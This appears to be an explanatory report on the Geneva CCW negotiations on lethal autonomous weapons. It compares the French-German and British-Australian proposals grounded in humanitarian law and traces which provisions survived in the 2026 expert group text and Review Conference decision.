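# The UK, France, Germany, Australia and allied states on autonomous weapons rules based on humanitarian law

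## What is being negotiated in Geneva, and where do these states stand?

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention in those tasks once a person has activated them. Some have existed for a long time. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) includes landmines, which it considers rudimentary, close-in guns that shoot down incoming missiles, and certain loitering munitions, which circle over an area until their sensors find a match for a target. The ICRC is most concerned about the trend towards swarms, artificial intelligence in targeting, and armies letting these weapons attack a wider range of targets and places.

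Since 2014, states have met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Australia and some of their allies have argued there for rules drawn from international humanitarian law (IHL), the existing law on the conduct of war. These governments agree on most of the law but disagree about what to do with it. After twelve years, the parties to the CCW have still not decided whether the outcome of the talks will be legally binding.

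### A treaty that runs on consensus

The CCW covers weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. States adopted it in October 1980, and it entered into force in December 1983. The UN Treaty Collection lists 128 parties, known as High Contracting Parties. The convention itself contains mostly general provisions, and its five protocols contain the rules on specific weapons. One protocol restricts incendiary weapons, for instance, and another bans lasers designed to blind people.

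Article 8 (English text in the East German law gazette Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1984) lets a review conference consider protocols on kinds of weapon that the existing protocols do not cover. These conferences are held about every five years, and the seventh met in November 2026. In practice, the parties must first agree to negotiate and then agree on a text. Each state then decides whether to accept the protocol. The protocol enters into force six months after the twentieth acceptance, and only for the states that accepted it.

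The parties to the CCW make decisions by consensus, which means that a text passes if nobody objects. A state that never intends to join a protocol can therefore stop the others from adopting one. A single state can also block procedural decisions. At the opening of the March 2026 session, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Russia's delegate accepted the rules of procedure on the condition that non-governmental organisations speak only within their competence and make no accusations against states. The delegate added that if the meeting ignored this condition, the decision to confirm the rules would be void.

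Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks from 2024, points out in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* that the CCW's parties include all the major military powers, which is not true of some other weapons treaties. He would rather take longer over a text that everybody supports than quickly adopt one with little support among those powers. Waiting is reasonable as long as those powers want some agreement in the end, but it achieves nothing if one of them does not. In November 2026, Russia's refusal to accept the word "negotiate" was enough to keep it out of the final decision, as Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

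### The law behind the proposals

Almost nothing in international humanitarian law (IHL) mentions autonomous weapons by name. The proposals in Geneva set out what the existing general rules of war require when a sensor reading triggers a strike without a new human decision. Five of these rules come up constantly. Most of the examples here are adapted from the ICRC's.

- Distinction: an attacker may target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. A weapon set to the sonar signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to hit a merchant ship, but one set to strike the utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over could easily hit a similar truck full of fleeing civilians.
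- Proportionality: the civilian harm that an attacker expects must not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A commander who sends loitering munitions to hunt for radars near a city has to weigh the likely harm around every radar that they might find.
- Precautions in attack: an attacker must do what is feasible to spare civilians, which includes calling off a strike that turns out to be unlawful. If an autonomous weapon strikes too fast for its operator to stop it, and a slower weapon would do the job, this rule may oblige the commander to use the slower one.
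- The ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons: IHL outlaws any weapon that its users cannot aim at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. A drone whose software keeps learning after launch, so that the operator cannot foresee what it will attack, would probably fall under this ban.
- Legal review: before a state adopts a new weapon, it must check whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A software update that changes how a drone selects its targets calls for a new review.

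Autonomy makes all of these harder to apply, for the same reason. Someone who fires a guided missile at a tank knows what they are attacking, where and roughly when, whereas someone who activates an autonomous weapon knows only a target profile (a shape, a heat signature, a speed), an area and a length of time. The ICRC considers the attack to start at activation, because that is the last moment a human can make the legal judgement. The commander therefore has to be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon might carry out in that area and period would be lawful. Nobody can do that for a large area over several days with civilians moving about. The ICRC concludes that users need to set tight limits on time, area, number of strikes and type of target, and that they should keep such weapons away from civilians altogether.

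Many states accept the five rules but reject some of those conclusions. The ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about which limits follow from existing law. Much of the argument in Geneva is about this disagreement, even when delegates seem to be arguing over wording.

### From informal meetings to the 2023 mandate

In 2013 the CCW's parties asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts on LAWS. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, informal meetings took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016 the Fifth Review Conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which began work the following year. The GGE is open to all parties rather than limited to a small panel, and other states, the ICRC and campaign groups attend as observers.

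By 2018 the GGE had four options: a binding treaty, a political declaration, more work on how existing law applies to humans and machines together, or no new measures, on the ground that IHL already covers the matter. Delegations have been choosing among roughly these four since. They agreed on guiding principles in 2019 but not on a substantive report in either of the next two rounds, and their 2022 report was short.

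The talks moved forward in November 2023, when the parties gave the GGE a three-year mandate. The *Final report* (2025) of the Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW reproduces the mandate in full. The group was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". It would meet for ten days a year, finish before the end of 2025 if possible, and report to the Seventh Review Conference in any case. In den Bosch drafted the elements in what he called the rolling text, which he revised after each round of talks. The GGE adopted a final version in September 2026.

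The phrase "without prejudging its nature" left open what kind of "instrument" might result. It could be a sixth CCW protocol, a declaration, a code of conduct or a compilation of existing law with advice on good practice. The GGE had no authority to choose. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC had called for a legally binding instrument, but the GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates in 2025 that agreeing one went beyond the mandate. The mandate also did not commit the parties to negotiate an instrument after the experts had listed its possible elements.

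The vagueness was meant to let governments that could not agree on the form of a text discuss its content, and for three years they did. But agreement on the elements was weaker evidence of agreement on a treaty than it looked. A delegation can accept a demanding sentence if it expects the sentence to end up in a non-binding declaration, and it may oppose the same sentence once somebody proposes to make it law.

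### Prohibit some, regulate the rest

Most of the drafting has followed what delegates call the two-tier approach. In the version based on IHL, states would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and regulate all others through requirements such as human control, testing, training, and limits on targets, time and area. By 2022, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, most states could agree that this approach was one possible way to proceed.

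Part of the approach's appeal is its ambiguity. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*, a newsletter from a disarmament group that monitors the talks, describes the weapons in the prohibited class as "prohibited, or deemed already unlawful under IHL". Governments can therefore sign up to the approach even if they disagree about whether it creates a new ban or restates an existing one.

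The ICRC argues that it is useful to ban even what the law already bans, because states disagree about what the law requires, and spelling out the consequences for a particular kind of weapon settles questions that the general rules leave open. It adds that early bans tend to work best, and cites blinding lasers, which states outlawed before any army had fielded them. But a new text would settle those questions only if it were specific, and fewer states agree as the wording becomes more specific.

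The ICRC and a government that would both describe themselves as supporters of the two-tier approach could still disagree about a sentry gun that fires at any person who enters a fenced strip near a front line. The ICRC wants a treaty to ban all autonomous weapons that target people, partly because a sensor may not be able to tell a soldier who is surrendering from one who is about to shoot. Such a treaty would make the gun illegal. A government that would prohibit only weapons with no lawful use at all could reply that there are no civilians in the strip, so the gun can comply with IHL in some circumstances and needs only regulation.

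### Treaty or promise

A protocol is a treaty, so a state that accepts it is bound under international law to the other parties to follow its rules. In a political commitment, such as a declaration or a code of conduct, governments announce what they intend to do. A government that breaks such a commitment may damage its reputation, but it hasn't broken the law. Political commitments can take effect faster because they don't need ratification.

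According to Reaching Critical Will, Switzerland told the GGE in 2022 that voluntary measures could usefully supplement binding rules but not replace them. The United States replied that IHL has often developed through non-binding texts, citing the Montreux Document, a 2008 text on private military companies.

IHL binds states whether they adopt a protocol or a non-binding declaration, so their duty to spare civilians does not depend on that choice. The choice matters for more specific rules, such as a time limit on every autonomous attack. A party to a protocol requiring such a limit would violate it by setting none, but if the requirement were only in a declaration, the same state could argue that IHL never demanded one.

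### Who wants what

One group centres on France and Germany, which joined Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden in a *Working paper* (2022) urging the GGE to seek consensus on the two-tier approach. The other group consists of Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which jointly submitted *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022) and *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). They described the draft articles as a clarification of existing law that creates no new obligation.

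In 2022 the division between the groups was unclear. France backed the American-led proposal as well as its own, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 3*, and thought the parties could adopt a code of conduct that year. By late 2025 the division was clearer. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland submitted a *Working paper* (2025) on behalf of 42 parties that said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. The 42 included France, Germany, Finland, Norway, Spain and Sweden, but not the Netherlands, which held the chair, or any of the six states in the British-Australian group.

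A state can be ready to negotiate without wanting a treaty now, but some states have proposed one. In 2022, eight countries, including Argentina, Costa Rica, Nigeria and the Philippines, submitted a paper on a "Protocol VI", according to a list kept by the UN disarmament office UNODA. Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed in October 2026 to negotiate a protocol over twenty-five days of meetings in 2027. Three of those seven belong to the European Union, and New Zealand is a close ally of Australia, which is another reason to be wary of the word "Western".

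Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), an AFP report, names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. The United States also co-wrote the draft articles, but this is consistent with its opposition. It told the UN that IHL already provides the prohibitions and regulations, and that states should spell out how these apply to LAWS, so it wanted a document as long as it made no new law. In November 2026, Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" at all.

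*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, counts 130 states that have at some point expressed general support for a binding instrument. By September 2026, 76 states had backed negotiations on the GGE's text. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, and some of the 76 had not explicitly endorsed a binding outcome. At the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a treaty, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

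The balance is closer among the most active countries. Of the 26 most active in the March 2026 session, Automated Decision Research found that 13 favoured a binding instrument, eight did not support one and five had no declared position. The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of the eight can hold up the other 127 parties.

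## What did the French-German and the British-Australian groups propose?

Both groups would prohibit autonomous weapons that no army could use lawfully, and regulate the rest. They disagree about whether to ban a weapon simply because no human controls it, and about whether the rules should become a treaty.

Each group developed its position in a series of working papers (WP). The table gives the last part of each paper's UN symbol, so WP.5 of 2021 is CCW/GGE.1/2021/WP.5.

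| Year | French-German group | British-Australian group |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | WP.4: France, Germany | |
| 2021 | WP.5 (27 September): France, Germany | |
| 2022 | WP.7 (9 August): Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden | WP.1 (March): the UK. WP.2 (March), principles and good practices: Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the UK, the US |
| 2023 | No paper | WP.4, draft articles (first revision 13 March): the same six states. Poland joined for the second revision |
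| 2024 | WP.3: Bulgaria, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, Norway | WP.10, draft articles: the same seven, with Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania |
| 2025 | WP.4, on the "human element": Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden | WP.7, draft articles: the same ten, with Czechia |

The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) lists Italy as a sponsor of the 2022 European paper, although the paper's cover omits it. By 2025, each group had eleven members and no state belonged to both, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Five of the eleven states behind the draft articles are in the European Union, so the two groups do not divide Europe from everyone else. Members of the two groups also sometimes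 worked together. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes a paper on bias in autonomous weapons that Canada and Germany wrote with Costa Rica, Ireland, Mexico and Panama.

### France and Germany: from a declaration to two tiers

In 2017 France and Germany proposed a political declaration followed by a code of conduct, both non-binding, and a committee of experts to keep governments informed about the technology. Acheson (2017), in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, reported from that November's session that most states saw a legally binding instrument as the best option.

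In 2019 the parties to the CCW adopted eleven guiding principles, which France and Germany presented as a political declaration through a diplomatic grouping called the Alliance for Multilateralism. One principle is that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons, and another is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them. The British disarmament group Article 36 (2019) pointed out that the 2019 version added only one paragraph to a list finished the year before. The declaration therefore added no commitments beyond what the GGE had already agreed.

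France and Germany set out the two-tier structure in their *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021). Governments would commit not to develop, produce, acquire, deploy or use "fully autonomous" lethal weapons that operate completely outside a human chain of command and control. They could have other lethal weapons with autonomous functions under conditions including legal review, human control, and limits on where and when the weapons operate. The outline also revived the 2017 proposal for an expert committee.

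The 2021 outline left the legal form open. It contains a "clear commitment" and a set of measures for each government to implement at home, but it does not require a treaty. *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Anand and Puscas, 2023), a comparison for the UN's disarmament research institute, likewise describes the outline's intended outcome as national measures and policies. *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, nevertheless credits Germany with promoting a "legally binding prohibition" since 2021.

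In August 2022, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden (2022) tied the ban more closely to existing law. They proposed that states first recognise that autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international law are "de facto prohibited". States would "therefore" also recognise that weapons operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command are unlawful.

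The sponsors did not explain that "therefore", but the guiding principles they cite suggest their reasoning. IHL requires people to judge whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and they cannot transfer responsibility for those judgements to a machine. If nobody controls the weapon and no commander is responsible for it, nobody is making the judgements, so its use cannot be lawful. On this reading, the ban only states what IHL already implies.

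The ban is narrow, because a weapon has to be *completely* outside human control to fall under it. Almost any weapon that a soldier has launched on a mission is under some human control. Most of the paper's practical effect would therefore come from its conditions for all other autonomous weapons:

- During development, people must test and certify the weapon and review its legality. Developers, commanders and operators must understand it well enough to predict and explain its behaviour.
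- Before a mission, people must set the rules of engagement, the objective and the types of target. They must also limit the area and duration, though these limits can vary with the situation.
- During use, people must exercise judgement about distinction, proportionality and precautions. They must approve any substantial change to the mission, and they must be able to switch the weapon off if necessary, "unless technically not feasible".
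- Afterwards, states must be able to review what the weapon did, investigate credible allegations of violations and prosecute suspects where appropriate.

The paper also includes training for operators and the people who make decisions about the weapon. It leaves out the expert committee.

The group submitted no new paper in 2023. Seven states, including Norway, submitted one in 2024. *Statement by Norway to the Group of Governmental Experts* (Sæter, 2024) explained its purpose to the GGE: IHL already limits the use of autonomous weapons, and the GGE should clarify those limits in a form suitable for a legally binding instrument. France and Germany had started with a political declaration in 2017, so the form the group had in mind had changed greatly, though the legal reasoning had barely changed.

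The 2025 paper, from eleven states, is devoted to the "human element", which the 2022 paper had addressed with the phrase "appropriate human control". France and Germany interpret this phrase slightly differently. According to the Lieber Institute, Germany wants control in both a weapon's design and its use, with the amount depending on the context. France also accepts that control can come partly from programming and from the framework of the mission, but is somewhat more permissive about when a human has to step in.

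### The British-Australian group: from good practices to draft articles

The British-Australian group first proposed guidance. In March 2022 the UK proposed that the GGE commission a manual on how IHL applies to these weapons, including which characteristics they need to comply and which make compliance impossible. Anand and Puscas note that the Montreux Document was one of its models. The same month, Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed their principles and good practices, which set out the relevant IHL and non-binding advice. Governments would apply the advice as they saw fit in their own systems and report on it voluntarily.

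A year later, in 2023, the same six states produced draft articles that looked much more like a treaty, with numbered provisions and a section on prohibitions.

Article 1 starts from the existing ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or are otherwise incapable of lawful use. The sponsors turned this into three rules for designers:

- From distinction, they derived a ban on designing an autonomous weapon to target civilians or civilian objects, or to spread terror among civilians.
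- From proportionality, they derived a ban on designing one for attacks that would "invariably" cause excessive civilian harm.
- From the principle that humans remain responsible for the use of force, they derived a ban on designing one for attacks that would not be the responsibility of its commanders and operators.

Because of the word "invariably", the second ban would not cover a weapon that would cause excessive harm in most attacks but not all. However, the same article includes a broader safeguard that allows states to develop an autonomous weapon only if people can anticipate and control its effects as distinction and proportionality require in the circumstances of its use.

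The draft articles are looser than the European paper on targets, duration and area, and none of them requires every mission to have a fixed time limit or boundary. Under the articles, developers should consider ways to "control, limit, or otherwise affect" the types of target, and the duration, geographical scope and scale of the operation. The examples include mechanisms that make a munition destroy or deactivate itself. Commanders should take into account how many civilians are likely to be in the area while the weapon is operating, and may need to move the attack or change its timing.

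The draft articles treat legal review as part of weapons development. Reviewers should ask, among other things, whether an army could use the weapon in accordance with the principles of distinction and proportionality. States should also train personnel to understand what the weapon's autonomous functions can and cannot do in the circumstances where they expect to use it, and should give them clear controls and written guidance. Much of this practical detail is worded with "should", while the firmest provisions, worded with "must", tend to repeat IHL. Article 7 states that the articles create no legal obligations and do not permit states to depart from existing ones.

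In Article 5 the sponsors also made a point in favour of autonomy, writing that commanders may need to consider using an autonomous weapon if it would reduce the danger to civilians. For example, a precise munition that times its own strike might do less damage than a bombing raid on the same target. The European paper of 2022 contains no equivalent.

### Where the groups differ

The table compares the 2022 European paper and the 2023 draft articles, with later statements where they clarify a position.

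| | French-German group | British-Australian group |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the prohibition | Existing IHL, and the inference that a weapon outside all human control cannot comply with it | Existing IHL, which the sponsors turn into rules on design |
| Ban on systems outside human control as such | Yes, if they are "completely" outside human control and a responsible chain of command | No separate ban, but commanders and operators must be responsible for attacks, and people must be able to anticipate and control the effects |
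| Wording of the human role | "Appropriate human control" throughout the life cycle | "Responsible chain of human command and control"; the UK also speaks of "context-appropriate human involvement" |
| Legal form | Open in 2022; Norway wanted wording fit for a binding instrument in 2024 | A clarification of existing law that creates no obligation |

The differences in wording matter less than the amount of argument about them suggests. According to a United Nations transcript, Australia told the GGE that "meaningful human control", the phrase many campaigners prefer, was vague and open to different interpretations. It was willing to accept "context-appropriate human control and judgment" as a compromise. Yet the UK maintains that context-appropriate involvement must result in meaningful human control, according to the Lieber Institute.

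In May 2023 governments from both groups were among the states that endorsed Germany and the Philippines' joint statement, *Translating the Progress at the GGE LAWS into a Substantive Outcome* (2023). The 52 states described a combination of prohibitions and regulations as an approach "we all share" and urged delegates to "dig beneath the labels of terminology". The sponsors of the draft articles had by then adopted the two-tier structure, so the groups looked closer than they had a year before.

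The disagreement over legal form was harder to resolve. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of Submissions UNSG report on autonomous weapons* (2024), Australia did not support negotiating a binding instrument that year, either in the CCW or in a parallel process. The Lieber Institute describes the UK as similarly reluctant and close to the American view that existing IHL and national measures are adequate.

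### A munition that hunts for radars

Suppose an officer launches a loitering munition over a valley to search for one type of enemy air-defence radar. The officer limits the search to an area twenty kilometres wide and to two hours. If the munition's sensors detect a matching radar, it dives at the radar and explodes without anyone approving the strike.

Under the 2022 European paper, this munition would fall into the regulated category. A human has chosen the target type, area and duration, so the munition doesn't operate completely outside human control. The army would have to test it, review its legality and train the people who use it. Before launch, the officer would have to judge the likely civilian harm and be confident that the munition would behave predictably.

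The paper does not explicitly require a human to approve each strike. It does require humans to "take critical decisions over the use of force", and a strict reader might argue that a strike is such a decision. But the approval it specifies is for substantial changes to the mission. If the munition found nothing and its software proposed searching the next valley, or adding missile launchers to its targets, a human would have to agree.

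If the software made those changes without approval, the army would be breaking the conditions for regulated weapons. It is less clear whether the munition would also fall under the ban, because the army's government could point out that an officer launched it and set its original mission. The ban would clearly apply to a munition that chose its own missions with no commander responsible for them, though it is hard to see why an army would want one.

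France's *Possible consensus recommendations* (2021) might even have left the original munition out of the rules altogether. The paper excluded "automated systems" from the proposed framework, along with remotely piloted ones, and a government could argue that a munition homing in on one preset signal is merely automated. The draft articles avoid this problem because their definition depends on whether the weapon can select and attack a target without further intervention, however simple its software.

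Under the draft articles, the munition would be illegal if its designers had built it to attack civilian weather radars, or if every strike would cause excessive civilian harm. It would also be illegal if nobody could anticipate and control its effects well enough in the circumstances for which the army developed it.

If the munition's sensors sometimes mistook an airport's radar for an air-defence radar, it would be too unreliable to use lawfully near a busy airport. Using it over a desert with no civilian radars could still be lawful. The draft articles would therefore restrict where the army uses the munition without banning it.

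Before a lawful mission the officer would have to assess whether the expected civilian harm was excessive. Article 4 lists six kinds of information that may be relevant:

- how many civilians are likely to be in the valley during those two hours
- how many enemy radars are there
- how well the munition tells them apart from other things
- how dangerous its explosion would be to people nearby
- how effective any precautions are
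- what the army would gain, including from forcing the enemy to divert resources

The officer might wait until night or arrange for someone to monitor the flight. Relying on the munition is easier to justify if the radars are guiding missiles at friendly aircraft and no alternative is available in time.

The proposals would treat the mission differently if the officer removed the two-hour limit. It would no longer meet the European paper's condition that humans set time limits. Under the draft articles, the officer would have to assess the risk for as long as the munition could operate, but could lawfully launch it if that assessment was favourable. The difference hardly matters for an ordinary munition, which soon runs out of fuel, but it would matter a great deal for one that could land, wait for days and take off again.

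### Does spelling out the law change anything?

Critics object that rules of this kind only repeat what the law already requires. In May 2023 the GGE concluded that states must not use autonomous weapons that are incapable of use in compliance with IHL. The campaign group Article 36 called this conclusion "circular" and thought it made a mockery of British, German and French claims that the CCW was the right place to deal with the issue. The objection also applies to the opening of Article 1 in the draft articles and to the "de facto prohibited" clause in the European paper. To apply such a rule, a government must already know which weapons it could use lawfully, and governments disagree about that.

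That March, Stop Killer Robots raised a related objection to letting states determine standards of control at their own discretion. Two armies could consider the same limits on the radar munition and reach opposite conclusions in good faith, without either breaking the draft articles.

Rules that go beyond restating existing IHL would have more definite effects. Besides its proposed ban on targeting people, the ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", meaning those that are military in themselves. These include an air-defence radar but not a civilian airport's radar that the enemy has taken over for military use, although the airport radar can be a lawful target under existing IHL because of that use. The ICRC's rule would prevent an army from attacking the airport radar with an autonomous munition. The draft articles would not prevent this, because their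 definition of a military objective includes objects that become targets through their location, purpose or use.

The sponsors reply that an army cannot tell from general principles alone how to apply them to a new technology. The United States had made this argument before the draft articles existed. The United States' *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), a statement to the GGE, called work on how IHL applies "critical to effectively implementing" several of the other guiding principles. The United States' *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) gave legal review as an example. If states work out what IHL requires of autonomous weapons, reviewers can ask better questions, and they can also use the review to consider good practice in how people and machines work together.

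The principle of distinction doesn't mention software, but an officer cannot apply it to the radar munition without knowing how often the munition mistakes one radar for another. The draft articles make that error rate part of the assessment. An army that took them seriously would need test results from realistic conditions and would have to explain them to the people who launch the weapon. That could change what the army buys and how it trains, even if the law stayed the same.

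The reply works much better for the regulations than for the prohibitions. A ban on weapons that nobody could use lawfully will cover very few weapons, since a manufacturer can usually name an empty stretch of sea or desert where its weapon would be safe to use. An army can also ignore the draft articles' advice on testing and training without breaking any new rule. It might still violate IHL, but someone would have to show that a particular attack was unlawful, often with evidence that only the army has.

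Norway's position in 2024 offered a way to accept the sponsors' reply and still address this weakness. States would clarify the limits that IHL already sets, but in wording that they could later make binding. This would make few weapons newly illegal. But if a protocol required realistic testing, a party would breach it by fielding an untested munition, even before the munition hit anything.

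## How much of their approach survived in the agreed text and the 2026 decisions?

The agreed text kept the two-tier structure and the principle that rules on autonomous weapons should come from IHL, but it left out several specific rules that one or both groups had proposed. Delegations cut some of these in the last two days of the GGE's mandate. In November 2026, the Review Conference put off the question of legal form until 2028.

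### The draft of December 2025

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, has five boxes. The GGE accepted the wording only provisionally, on the understanding that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed.

- Box I (characterisation) uses the familiar definition of LAWS and adds that a weapon still counts if an operator has set the parameters of its targets. IHL has no definition of an autonomous weapon, so this box only settles which weapons the other four apply to.
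- Box II (applicable law) consists of existing IHL, which applies fully to LAWS and binds people and states, not machines. It includes the Martens clause, a passage dating from 1899 under which custom, humanity and "the dictates of public conscience" protect people where no treaty does.
- Box III (prohibitions and human control) opens with the same ban as the draft articles, on weapons that have no lawful use. It also prohibits attacks on civilians, and any use of LAWS whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. Lawful use needs "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States should ensure this through a responsible chain of command, limits on targets, duration, area and number of strikes, human intervention in any significant change to the mission, and a way to deactivate the weapon. The prohibitions restate IHL, whereas the control measures are practical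 ways of complying with it.
- Box IV (life cycle) recommends legal reviews, further reviews after significant modifications, realistic testing, training, and measures against biased data and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Of these, only the legal review is an express treaty duty, and only for parties to Additional Protocol I of 1977, which the United States and Türkiye have not joined.
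- Box V (accountability) applies the ordinary duties to prevent, investigate and punish violations, and adds advice on clear controls and written guidance.

This draft included ideas from both groups. "Context-appropriate" was British and Australian language, and the advice on training, guidance and controls closely followed the draft articles. The European paper of 2022 had included human approval of changes to the mission. But the separate ban on weapons completely outside human control, which France and Germany had been proposing since 2021, was already missing. The draft contained only the general requirement of human judgement and control.

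### What the GGE agreed in September 2026

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and Robert in den Bosch presented it the following week to the committee preparing the Review Conference. The United States singled out two advances, the characterisation of LAWS and the paragraphs on control and human judgement, and many other delegations praised the same two, according to an automatic transcript (the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*).

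The characterisation depends on what a weapon can do. According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch stated for the record shortly before the adoption that neither a weapon's design purpose nor its primary function matters. An air-defence gun whose crew normally approves every shot would therefore count if it can also pick targets and fire without that approval. This is close to the definition in the draft articles and leaves little room for France's 2021 idea of excluding "automated systems".

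The characterisation has one important exception, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the conference documents. It does not cover a weapon when the people planning or carrying out the attack choose the specific target and the timing. In den Bosch explained that they could also choose a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation they had identified. Choosing a category and letting the weapon select targets within it would not be enough. So an officer who sends a munition to search a valley for one type of radar is using a LAWS, but an officer who has located a particular radar battery and timed a strike on it might not be.

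The GGE also agreed that compliance with the law requires control and human judgement. According to 日本時事新聞's summary of the measures, states should keep LAWS under a responsible human chain of command, set appropriate limits on target types and on the operation's scale, duration and area, and be able to stop or neutralise the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against bias in data and AI models. Italy noted that people may exercise judgement and control directly or indirectly. Türkiye stated for the record that these provisions create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control.

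### What dropped out

The table lists provisions that delegations or the ICRC missed in September.

| Provision | In the December 2025 draft? | Who noted its removal |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit | Yes | Brazil, ICRC |
| Commitment not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that have no lawful use | Yes | Austria, Belgium, Brazil |
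| New legal review after modifications | Yes | France, Ireland |
| Human approval of significant changes to the mission | Yes | France, Norway |
| Ethical considerations | Yes | Cuba, Ireland, Panama |
| Reliability, predictability and traceability | Not in those words | Brazil, Cuba, Ireland, Norway |

Brazil told the preparatory committee that reliability, predictability and traceability had been in every previous version of the rolling text. The December version does not contain those words, but it would have had states ensure that people understand what a weapon can do and can anticipate its effects. Ireland traced the lost wording to the chair's draft of 5 June 2026. The GGE discarded these requirements at the end, but they had been less settled than Brazil implied.

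In den Bosch removed the commitment on manufacturing and stockpiling on 3 September. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening states' existing duties. He left the matter to possible future negotiations.

Switzerland called that day's draft the minimum it needed to move forward, and Belgium warned against diluting it further. Armenia welcomed its safeguards on reliability. By the following night the reliability wording was gone too, but Switzerland, Belgium and Armenia did not block the report. The wording on human approval of mission changes was probably dropped in the same final hours, since Türkiye was still recording its interpretation of a clause on mission parameters that afternoon. Austria complained that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes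 at the last minute, but didn't name them. Consensus favours states that are willing to end without a report, and the states that wanted a strong text also badly wanted one they could take to the Review Conference.

The most serious loss is the ban on weapons with unpredictable effects. IHL already bans weapons whose effects users cannot limit. The December draft also required that people be able to anticipate the effects, which is the main difficulty with a weapon that chooses its own targets. The draft articles had a similar safeguard, so this was an idea from the British-Australian side as well as an ICRC demand. Parties to Additional Protocol I remain bound by the older rule, but the GGE did not agree on what it means for autonomous weapons.

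### Are there still two tiers?

France said the report confirmed the combination of prohibitions and regulations, and Spain said the report's structure followed the two-tier approach. Cuba said that approach was one of the things the GGE had lost.

France and Spain are right about the structure. The ICRC also credited the GGE with developing a "structure of prohibitions and restrictions". But the first tier, the prohibitions, now has very little substance. Brazil said the GGE had diluted the clear language on prohibitions, and the ICRC told the committee that the report mostly restates general principles and rules of IHL without turning them into operational guidance. A government would learn little from such prohibitions about whether it could field a particular weapon. Cuba overstated its case, but its complaint is fair if a prohibition has to rule out something that governments might otherwise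 consider lawful.

More of the second tier survived. The text keeps the limits on targets, time and area, the chain of command and the measures against bias. The wording on legal review may have become stronger. The December draft used "should", whereas Türkiye's statement on 4 September refers to a "must" in the paragraph on reviews. Türkiye accepted that word only as a reference to each state's existing obligations, so a state outside Additional Protocol I could argue that its obligations had not changed.

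The outcome is closer to the 2023 draft articles than to the 2022 European paper. It has a broad definition, general prohibitions taken from IHL, and practical measures that create no new obligations. The European group kept its limits on missions but lost its separate ban and its requirement that a human approve changes to the mission.

### Who was ready to negotiate?

The disagreement over procedure had become public in September 2025, when Brazil delivered the statement by 42 states, including France and Germany but not the United Kingdom or Australia. The statement called the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations", as quoted in sharing4good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*. At the GGE's last session, Brazil spoke for 47 states and Algeria for the African parties. Ireland said these statements together represented a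 majority of the CCW's members.

The United Kingdom told the preparatory committee in September 2026 that it wanted "a new mandate that builds on the results" of the GGE, broad support for the next step, and continued use of legal, military and technical expertise. Above all, it wanted to preserve the consensus the GGE had just reached. It did not ask for negotiations or rule them out, and it did not mention legal form. On 3 September, Australia described the text as a firm basis for consensus and asked other delegations to propose only the changes needed to reach agreement.

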